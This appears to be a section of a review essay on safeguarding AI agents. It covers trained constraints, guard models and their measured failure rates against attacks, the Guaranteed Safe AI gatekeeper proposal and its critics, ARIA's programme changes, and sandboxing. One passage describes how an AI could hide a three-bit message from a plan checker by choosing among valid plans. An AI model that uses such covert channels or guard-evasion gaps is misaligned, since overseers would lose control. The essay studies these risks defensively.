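Agents can sometimes finish their work even when some of their actions are blocked. Whether they do depends on how capable they are and whether they have another option after a block, much as a shield depends on its fallback. The evidence is still limited. Dantas and colleagues rate seven of the field's nine main claims, including the finding of Sah and colleagues, at the lowest level of certainty, usually because only one or two studies support them.

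### Training the model to be safe

Formal rules check a language model's actions without changing the model. Developers can also train the model to avoid harm. Safe RLHF, an early example from 2023, treats training as a constrained MDP. One learned model scores an answer's helpfulness, another scores its harmfulness, and a Lagrangian multiplier adjusts the weight on harm. Dantas and colleagues describe a successor for agents that use tools. It trains the agent in an isolated test environment, classifies actions as benign, malicious or sensitive, and adjusts the reward accordingly.

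Like other learned constraints, these methods limit harm only on average. They also have the weakness that their cost signal is a learned estimate of human judgement, whereas a robot's cost signal can register an actual fall.

Another method, Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, trains a model by having it criticise and revise its own answers using a list of written principles. Nobody has to translate the principles into logic, and they can apply to situations their writers didn't foresee, such as a reply that gives away Ben's address. But Dantas and colleagues point out that two principles may conflict, and that nobody can prove the model complies with any of them.

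The "policy in the prompt only" rows above show how well training alone makes a model follow the rules in its instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better than Gemini 3 Flash on the airline tasks, but on the retail tasks Gemini 3 Flash had slightly more runs without a violation (90.4% against 87.7%). A more capable model does not always follow the rules more reliably, at least by this measure.

### Guard models

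A *guard model* is a learned classifier or language model that evaluates another model's inputs, outputs or actions. It plays roughly the role of a safety critic, but it can take a policy written in ordinary language as input and evaluate free text as well as tool calls.

LlamaFirewall, which Meta uses in production, combines two learned detectors with a program that checks generated code for security flaws. According to Dantas and colleagues, it reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo by 90%, to 1.75%. Some attacks still succeeded, so LlamaFirewall does not guarantee an agent's safety.

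DynaGuard, a guard model that reads a policy supplied by the user, did less well in Kamath and colleagues' tests. On ordinary retail tasks, Qwen3-32B followed the rules in 77% of runs with DynaGuard, up from 38% without a guard, but it finished only 9.6% of tasks within the rules, down from 25.5%. On the 17 tasks with forbidden requests, the agent did the forbidden thing slightly more often with DynaGuard than without it, a difference of about one task. NeMo Guardrails did not change how often Claude Opus 4.6 broke the rules on airline tasks.

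A guard model may have trouble with rules about the order of actions because it has to work out from a long conversation whether the agent has verified the right customer. A formal monitor looks this up in its record. However, a guard model may recognise an insulting or misleading reply, which a rule about tool calls does not cover.

### The same four kinds of knowledge

Both approaches rely on the kinds of prior knowledge that shields and learned constraints need.

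| Knowledge | Formal rules on tool calls | Learned safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as unsafe | A correct formal rule for each part of the policy | Examples, human judgements or written principles |
| How the world responds | Nothing for rules about past calls; tool contracts to verify a plan; recorded runs for a forecast | Nothing explicit, but training must resemble real use |
| Safe start or fallback | A refusal, a human, or another path in a verified plan | A refusal or a human, if the model or its guard recognises the danger |
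| Sight of the state | A complete and trustworthy record of calls, results and approvals | The relevant text, which may include an attacker's |
| Promise | Hard, for the stated rules and the calls that pass through the check | Soft, with a failure rate that varies by model and task |

A shop could put a formal rule on the refund tool and use a guard model for the agent's replies. The formal rule works because the name and inputs of a refund call show almost everything that matters about it. A terminal is much harder to guard with a formal rule, because a single call can start a program of any length, and the text of the call may show little about what that program will do.

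## Could anyone write down enough about the world to shield a general-purpose agent?

A general-purpose agent can run programs, send emails, order goods and advise people. To shield it the way a designer shields a water tank, someone would have to describe everything these actions could lead to. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that researchers should attempt this for the most capable AI systems. Their proposal has three components:

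- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world,
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable, and
- a *verifier*, which produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification within the world model.

A classical shield is a small version of this. The abstraction of the tank is the world model, the rules about the valve and the water level are the specification, and the program that computes the winning region is the verifier.

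The certificate can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10, and only the top three levels give strong guarantees. A test program that would cover every possible input given unlimited time reaches only level 6, because nobody knows how much it has missed when it stops.

The AI itself can supply the proof. A simple program called a *gatekeeper* checks each proposed plan and its proof, and lets the plan through only if the proof is correct. Finding a proof can be very hard, but a few hundred lines of code can check one, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it.

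### Five premises

The main objections appear in Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) and in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, answers both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

| Premise | Main objection |
|---|---|
| Testing alone cannot justify enough trust in a very capable AI | For real machines, estimates are all that engineers ever get |
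| A world model can cover every effect that matters for safety | Biology and society are too complex, and much of the data does not exist |
| A formal specification can capture harm | Nobody can define harms such as misinformation precisely |
| A verifier can prove that the AI meets the specification within the model | Large neural networks are too big to analyse |
| The proof also holds for the real system | Proofs are about symbols, and the real system may not match them |

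Dalrymple and colleagues support the premise about testing by noting that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. They add that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, before engineers had a better theory of bridges. Most of the dispute is about the other four premises.

### Can a model cover enough of the world?

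Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA to order and comes with a proof that it cannot make anything harmful. Dickson argues that predicting what a new virus does to people would mean simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

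Ammann replies that the model only has to be conservative, like the abstraction behind a shield, and does not have to predict the illness. To show that a virus cannot infect people, a program could compare each viral protein with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it enter a cell. Ammann acknowledges that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and that the wider biosecurity plan built on it is too hard for current technology.

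Dickson also mentions that someone could insert harmful DNA directly into human cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The check could miss this DNA because it would not need a protein to let it into the cell. A conservative model can be vague about how each kind of harm happens, but its designer still has to know every route by which harm can occur.

Steve Omohundro, another co-author, suggests a simpler rule in a comment on Ammann's post. The machine would make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. A program can check this without a model of biology, much as it can check a rule about tool calls. But the board still has to judge every sequence, and the machine could not make a new vaccine until the board had approved it.

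A conservative model is easy to write if it doesn't matter how much it forbids. "Anything can happen after any action" is true of every possible world, but a shield built on it would block everything. Hatfield-Dodds, in another comment on Ammann's post, doubts that anyone can write a model that is both conservative and useful. The problem is worst for human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of things each person might do and proving that the AI is safe for all of them. The AI can hardly act if the range is too wide, but too narrow a range leaves out real dangers, as Uber's software did with jaywalkers.

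Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can plan well enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This does not quite follow, because the world model has to cover every plan that might work, and an attacker needs only one. The AI's knowledge may also be spread across its network in a form that no human can check.

### Allowing for errors in the model

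A safety guarantee can allow for possible errors in the model. Suppose a verifier has proved a plan safe for *n* steps within the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that the plan is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this bound is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Keeping it at 95% for 1,000 steps requires an ε of at most about 1 in 19,500.

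Someone has to estimate ε from evidence about the world, because no proof can supply it. The final figure is therefore only as reliable as that estimate. This supports Dickson's view that engineers will get estimates, not guarantees, for physical systems. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit.

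Ammann suggests approving an AI for a short period and then verifying it again or shutting it down. A runtime monitor could also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a backup controller if the two differ. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but says a real guarantee would make it pointless. This is a fair criticism of the word "guaranteed" but a weaker one of the method, because the guarantee depends on the model, which the monitor checks.

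### Harm, outputs and real machines

Dickson uses misinformation to show how hard it is to specify harm. A genuine photograph with the wrong caption can mislead people, and a chatbot's developer cannot know where its answers will end up. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is a vague concept, and add that a measurable substitute may stop matching what people mean by harm once a capable AI optimises for the substitute.

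Ammann's answer is to specify which states, such as an overloaded power line, are off limits in a particular application, rather than to specify harm in general. Ammann agrees that the approach does not suit chatbots, and recommends it for areas that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds is frustrated that advocates cite narrow, well-understood areas to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite powerful general-purpose AI to argue that it is necessary.

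The objection that large networks are too big to analyse is easier to answer, because the gatekeeper checks the plan, not the network that produced it. A shield's guarantee likewise holds whatever the learner does. Neither requires verifying the network itself, which Hatfield-Dodds says is far beyond what verification tools can handle even at a few billion parameters, and Ammann largely agrees.

Checking the plan leaves one loophole. If eight plans all pass, the AI can send a three-bit message by choosing among them. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the plan is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that plan or decline, which conveys at most one bit.

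Even a correct proof covers only part of a real system. According to Dickson, engineers used a verification tool called PropCheck on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The tool could rule out certain bugs, but not a broken transistor or bad weather. According to figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk. By those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

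Someone also has to show that the proof describes the machine actually being used. Dickson notes that people who use a chatbot over the internet cannot check what is running at the other end. Ammann proposes cryptographic methods and tamper-resistant hardware, but Ammann's 2026 programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, still lists this problem as an open challenge.

### Safeguarded AI changes course

That thesis sets out the aims of the largest project based on these ideas. Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government research funder. ARIA's original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

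The programme has since dropped much of this plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained why it had cancelled an £18 million effort to develop specialised AI for the purpose. General AI models had improved so quickly that Dalrymple expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The programme redirected the money to software tools for modelling and proof.

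ARIA then cancelled a planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the round was meant to demonstrate a safer alternative to open access through chat, on the assumption that developers might keep high-risk AI from the public. That assumption turned out to be wrong. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, writes in the thesis that an early international agreement on gatekeepers has also become less likely.

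The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity. In a later version of its page, ARIA invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs of the software's most important properties. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks what they build. Each proof must come with a clear statement of its assumptions and the attacks it covers.

The original plan was to put a gatekeeper around the AI, which requires a model of everything the AI might affect. The new plan is to strengthen the systems that a dangerous AI, or a person using one, might attack. This requires a model of each system and its possible attackers, but not of the AI's goals or of society as a whole. This plan does not make the AI itself safe, and it cannot prevent harm that involves no break-in, such as persuading someone to do something dangerous.

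### What cheap proof changes

When Ammann replied to the critics, the evidence for automated proof included success rates on one set of mathematical problems, which had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. AI can now do far more. In *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Anthropic describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete proof of the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. With only occasional high-level instructions from humans, the agents finished in 11 days a job that people had expected to take years. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

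*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) reports a larger project, in which Axiom's staff and dozens of agents wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days to prove the classification of finite simple groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report that they found a problem in one published argument and used a different route.

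These projects make it much harder to argue that proofs are too laborious to write. But in both cases the agents knew exactly what they had to prove, whereas there is no agreed one-line statement of "this plan harms nobody". Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line, and a program confirmed that Claude had proved the same statement that appears in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean.

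AI can write both formal definitions and proofs. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* (2026) turned a reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry, including its definitions, into 16 million lines of Lean. But mathematicians had already written those definitions precisely, so the task was to translate them. AI could similarly help an engineer turn a complete software manual into a formal model, but an engineer who needs to know how slippery a warehouse floor is would still have to measure it.

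Modelling an environment still depends heavily on people. The team on one ARIA project interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains to build mathematical models of those chains. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents should learn models that a verifier can analyse and whose error is measured. That would reduce the work of writing a model, but the agents would still need data, including data about dangerous situations.

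For software, a specification sometimes already exists. When an AI translates an old program into a new language, the specification can require both programs to behave identically, although the new program then inherits any old mistakes that the specification does not forbid. Otherwise, someone has to specify what the software should do. Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI makes writing specifications faster but not reliable. Soteria's rules, for example, took a few hours to draft with a language model but still needed correcting after an audit. Under Ammann's thesis, trust is expected to depend more on specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce, so funding goes to tools that help people check those specifications and assumptions.

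Automated provers can help with that checking. In the previous section, a faulty refund rule let Ana collect Ben's refund after she had verified her own identity. A company could use a prover to check whether the rule ensures that only the person who placed an order can receive the refund. The proof would fail, and the prover could return Ana's case as a counterexample. When each check takes little time and effort, the company can run thousands, and an AI can suggest many of them. A person still has to decide which results are acceptable.

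Easier proofs could also make more detailed abstractions practical, which would allow less cautious shields. The mathematical results make this plausible but don't show that it would work for a power grid or a factory.

The proof checker also relies on assumptions. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let Lean accept a nonsensical proof a few lines long. Lean's logic and its compiled code gave different answers to the same question about a piece of text, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. The core of the checker was sound, and a list of the proof's assumptions showed that the proof relied on the compiler. Claude's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises readers to run tests before trusting AI-written Lean code, and notes that for many recent results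 nobody has yet run such tests systematically.

### Inside the sandbox and outside it

A *sandbox* is a closed part of a computer where a program can run without access to the rest. Engineers wrote the rules of this environment, so they can know them far better than the rules of a living cell or a society. One terminal command can start a program of any length, but a safeguard in a sandbox does not have to analyze that program. The program can reach files, memory or the network only through the operating system, so engineers can try to prove that the operating system confines every possible program.

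Researchers have already done this kind of work by hand. Ammann's thesis cites seL4, a small operating-system core with a formal proof. In a US defence research programme, seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter that carries people. But such proofs assume that the hardware works as described, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware.

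The table compares a sandbox with less controlled settings.

| Setting | Source of the model | A rule that a program could check | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed computer | Code and hardware manuals | No program reads memory outside the sandbox | Hardware faults and anything that leaves the sandbox |
| DNA machine with an approved list | None needed beyond the machine itself | The machine makes only listed sequences | Whether the list is right |
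| Drug supply chain | Records and interviews | Planned stock never falls below a set level | Unexpected demand and human decisions |
| New virus | Incomplete biology | No viral protein can let the virus into a human cell | Unknown proteins and other routes to harm |
| Advice to a stranger | No adequate model of the person | Only narrow rules, such as a ban on certain words | Whether the advice misleads or harms |

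The results of most useful work eventually have to leave the sandbox. If an agent repairs a shop's payment software, a verifier can check the new code against a specification before anyone installs it. But if the agent emails a supplier to persuade them to lower a price, the sandbox can control whether the email goes out and to whom, while a proof about the operating system doesn't establish what the supplier will do after reading it.
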